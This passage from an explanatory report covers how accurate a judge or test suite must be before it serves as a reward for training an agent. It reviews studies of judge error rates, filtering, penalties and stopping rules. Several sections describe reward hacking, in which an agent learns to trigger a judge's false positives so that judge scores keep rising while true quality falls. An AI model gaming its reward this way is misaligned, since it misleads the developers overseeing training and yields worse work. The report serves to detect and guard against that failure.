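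They then used five of the scorers, a rule-based checker and four model judges, to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The judges' accuracies were 61.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, 81.1% for Qwen3-1.7B, 92.0% for Qwen3-4B and 94.8% for gpt-oss-20b. Yan and colleagues conclude that more accurate judges led to larger gains and that weak ones could make the model worse. They tested no scorer between 81.1% and 92.0%, so the experiment can't show where in that range the change occurs or whether it is sudden.

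The threshold also conflicts with the theory of random errors. Because half the answers were right, J is twice the accuracy minus one, or about 0.62 for the 81.1% judge. Random errors at that level should slow learning without reversing it, and Rad and colleagues' model improved in training even when J was 0.3. So the weaker judges' errors were probably not random, or the judges did much worse on the trained model's answers than on the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy wouldn't reveal either problem.

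The same judge can also be above the threshold on one set of answers and below it on another. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 92.0% on the main set but 72.4% on a harder set of answers that other judges had disagreed about. The rule-based checker's accuracy was 67.0% on the main set and 76.0% on the harder one. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the main set fell to 74.4% without reference answers. The company's contract summaries have no reference answers, and Yan and colleagues excluded open-ended questions.

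The result is a good reason to distrust weak judges, but it doesn't support a general minimum of 81% or 92%. A more useful minimum is for the lower end of J's interval, measured on the agent's own work, to be clearly above zero for every type of task.

### Avoiding false positives or maximizing J

A developer can usually make a judge stricter, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers disagree about how strict a judge should be. By their account, Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritizing precision, the share of accepted work that is good, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximizing J.

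Neither paper fits its assigned side neatly. Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are especially dangerous. In the current version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish a general preference. Their test of unequal error rates randomly decided whether to reverse the scores of all the good attempts in a group, and separately whether to reverse those of all the bad ones. If only one set was reversed, every attempt had the same score and the model learned nothing from the group. If both were reversed, so was the update. Exchanging the two error rates therefore made no difference, so the test couldn't show which error was worse.

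The best reason to avoid false positives is that an agent can learn to produce them. They also do more damage when most attempts fail. Plesner and colleagues trained the same model with two model judges, both of which accepted more than 90% of good work. The smaller judge had lower precision, and the model's best test score with it was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.900 with real tests. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in other ways too.

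Precision rises whenever the agent succeeds more often, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge can also reach perfect precision by accepting almost nothing, but the agent would learn very little. False negatives matter more late in training. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the remaining errors fall in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the judge never rejects good work, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does.

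For random errors, the choice between a stricter and a more lenient judge matters less than the argument implies. A judge that passes 20% of bad work and fails 10% of good work has a J of 0.70, as does a stricter one that passes 5% of bad work and fails 25% of good work. With groups of eight and division by the standard deviation, the stricter judge's average update is about 14% larger than the lenient judge's when the agent succeeds one time in ten. When the agent succeeds nine times in ten, the lenient judge's is about 11% larger.

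Exploitable errors matter much more, because the false-positive rate can rise to 100% during training, however high J was at the start. A sensible order is to first remove the false positives the agent could learn to trigger, even if J drops a little, and then choose the setting with the highest J. No experiment has tested this order on agents doing varied work.

### Matching the use to the evidence

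A score that isn't good enough for full reinforcement may still have a use.

| Use | What the tests should show | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | Scores are repeatable and errors are stable | The contract judge |
| Filter training examples | Accepted work is clearly better than average, and someone can check it | The contract judge, with the lawyer checking the passes |
| Reinforce weakly | J is clearly above zero for every type of task, but some doubts remain about triggers or omissions | The test suite |
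| Reinforce fully | The known triggers no longer work, and people audit what the score omits | The repaired ledger script |

Filtering a fixed set of attempts once gives the agent less chance to discover the judge's weaknesses than reinforcement does. But filtering with the contract judge would raise the share of good summaries only from 70% to 81% (68 of the 84 it passed), so the lawyer should check the summaries that passed before the agent is trained to imitate them.

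Judge quality matters for filtering too. Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics solutions that a judge had accepted, and got consistently better results with gpt-oss-20b as the judge than with a judge that was 73% accurate. A weak score may work better as one influence among several than as a filter. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker with a precision of only 25% to 39% that improved training when researchers used it to adjust the weight of a model's votes on the right answer, but hurt training when they used it to discard answers.

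One way to reinforce weakly is to strongly penalize drift from the reference copy. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, doubling an already strong penalty roughly halves the change in the agent's success rate, whether J makes it rise or fall. If J is negative, the penalty can prevent a total collapse, but the agent still ends up worse than it started.

The company can reinforce bug fixes more strongly once it has added hidden tests with new inputs. It doesn't have to improve every test suite at once. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of 16 sample programs per task predicted which suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives the audit had found.

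The ledger script should count missing entries as wrong. Someone should also correct the bookkeeper's version using the invoices, because all six of the script's false positives were mistakes that the agent and the bookkeeper had both made.

### When to stop and when to check again

During training, the company needs a separate measure that can catch errors the reward misses. For summaries, the lawyer could score a random sample against the contracts. If the judge's scores keep rising and the lawyer's don't, the agent is probably learning to raise the judge's scores without writing better summaries.

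This happened with the smaller judge that Plesner and colleagues tested. The trained model's score on real tests rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.704 at step 39, then fell to 0.652 by the end, while the judge's scores kept rising. Stopping near the peak would have preserved most of the gain. (The highest of many checks is partly luck, so a developer should measure the chosen version again on new tasks.)

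The company should write its stopping rules before training starts. For example:

- Pause if the judge's pass rate has risen by ten points since the last check and the lawyer's has not risen.
- Return to the last good version if the lawyer's pass rate falls at two checks in a row.
- Stop at once if someone confirms that the agent is exploiting the score.

The second rule requires two falls because single checks are noisy. If the lawyer reads 100 summaries at each check and passes about 70, a difference of up to 13 points between two checks could be due to chance. Using the same contracts each time reduces this noise, as long as the agent never trains on them.

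An average score can also hide losses. In research that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their first-try accuracy stayed flat or rose. In another experiment, training with uncorrected scoring errors lowered a small Llama model's score on a general science test from 73.9 to 43.9. The independent measure should therefore include a separate score for each type of work and cover some work outside the training tasks.

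Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For an agent already in use, Zhang and Esposito give a formula for the best interval between checks when sampling error is small compared with drift:

interval = √[2c / (κ × q)]

Here c is the cost of a check, κ is the weekly cost of each unit of uncertainty (measured as a variance), and q is the variance that drift adds each week. If q is four times as large, the company should check twice as often. An agent in training can change more in a day than one in use does in a month, so checks during training should be scheduled by the number of updates rather than by date. Zhang and Esposito also show that checking has no value if no result would change what the company does.

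Re-checks take more work as the agent improves, because bad summaries become rarer. If training cuts the share of bad summaries from 30% to 10%, the lawyer has to read three times as many summaries to estimate the judge's false-positive rate with the same precision. If she can't read that many, the interval for J will widen, and the company should reinforce the judge's verdicts less strongly or stop using them as a reward.
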